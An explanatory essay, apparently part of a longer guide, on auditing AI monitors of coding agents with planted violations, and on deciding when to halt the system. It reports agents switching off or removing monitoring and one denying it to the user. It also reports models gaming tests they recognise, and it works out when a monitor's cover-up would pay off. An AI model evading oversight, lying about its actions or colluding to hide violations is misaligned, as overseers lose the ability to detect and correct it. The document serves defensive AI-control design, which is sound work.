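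Writing 300 different invitations is harder than running them. The company might write 30 and vary each in ten ways, but a monitor that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the results for the ten versions have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for panels of judges makes them equivalent to only 2.7 independent trials. All 300 invitations are then equivalent to 81 independent trials.

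| Correlation between versions | Independent trials that 300 are worth | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The company can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. It has to use a version of the system that does fail, such as one with a measure removed.

### When a monitor recognises the test

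A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it does at work. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a monitor recognizes 80% of the invitations as tests and always refuses those. Only the other 60 trials are then evidence of its normal behavior, and the limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognizes every invitation, even a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves at work.

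Current models often recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study in which six OpenAI models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of comparable cases from real use. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than any recent Claude model before it except its twin, Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

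Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic noted about Mythos 5 in June 2026, so its researchers also examine the models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card leaves out whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

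Mixing models from different developers may not avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the study that Infobae describes, tested whether OpenAI's agents respected warnings they came across in their work. All six models respected them less often in tests than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of runs where they correctly guessed the purpose of the test, but in only 23% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Merely telling the models that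 they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose did. The tests matched the real cases only approximately.

A small experiment with Fable 5.2 found the opposite effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

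Whether a monitor can tell planted violations from real ones matters more than how often it suspects a test. A monitor that suspects every violation of being a test still has a reason to report them all. In the company's design, 20 of every 22 violations are planted, so a cover-up is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds ten times the penalty, as in the earlier example. Suppose the monitor suspects 80% of planted violations and 10% of real ones of being tests. The violations it doesn't suspect then include 4 planted ones for every 1.8 real ones. Covering these up is worthwhile once the gain exceeds 2.2 times the penalty, so most of the deterrence is gone.

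The company can measure whether monitors recognize planted violations by giving a fresh copy of each monitor 100 planted violations and 100 real ones from the past, and asking it to sort them. A copy that gets about half right can't tell them apart, unless it is hiding the ability. Monitors that only read text may find it harder to spot a test than agents do. Infobae reports that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can give a test away, and the company's monitors have no tools. If the company plants a violation in a real change and matches the style of the agent that wrote the change, the monitors have few other clues.

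Tests remain useful even when models recognise some of them. A failure shows that a monitor is capable of covering up, although the rate may differ in real use. Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute rates. If failures double after the company removes isolation, and the monitors recognise both versions of the test equally often, isolation was probably preventing some failures. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), fixed tests are one of three methods, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. For the company using these monitors, the closest equivalents to the other two are its logs and its human checks of live changes.

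### When to stop the system

Some failures won't appear in any test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work at OpenAI weakened the monitoring around them. In one, the monitor kept recording problems, but its alerts no longer reached a person. In the other, an agent removed the monitor from a system it was rebuilding and denied it when the user asked. OpenAI has also seen agents launch new workloads with monitoring turned off. The agents could change whether alerts were delivered and whether new workloads had to be monitored, and nothing outside their control enforced either.

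The company should decide in advance which signs will stop the system:

- Reports fall to zero. Each monitor in the design should raise about 14 flags a day, counting false alarms and planted cases, so chance would practically never produce a day with none. The company should suspend the monitor that has gone quiet, or the whole system if several do.
- People receive fewer reports than the log contains, or a change goes live without three recorded verdicts. Either means that something has bypassed the review, and one case is enough to stop releases.
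- Verdicts depend on the pairing. The company should keep a suspicious pair apart until it has tested them with planted cases. If the tests confirm the leniency, the monitor leaves the pool and people recheck what it approved for that agent.
- A monitor contacts the network or writes outside its output store. The design gives it no way to do either, so the first instance of unexplained traffic should stop the system.
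- The monitors catch planted violations much more often than the real ones that come to light later. They may have learned to tell them apart.

In 16 hours, the company's staff can check about 96 changes at ten minutes each, so stopping would leave roughly nine in ten changes waiting. If the company hasn't decided which changes are urgent, it will be under pressure to explain the warning away.

The company with the coding agents can restart in stages. It could resume low-risk changes first, once it has found the cause and the monitors have passed a new set of invitations. It should keep that set in reserve, because monitors may recognise the old one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar staged restart. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to watch them, then resumed most training but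 kept some environments closed until people could review them.
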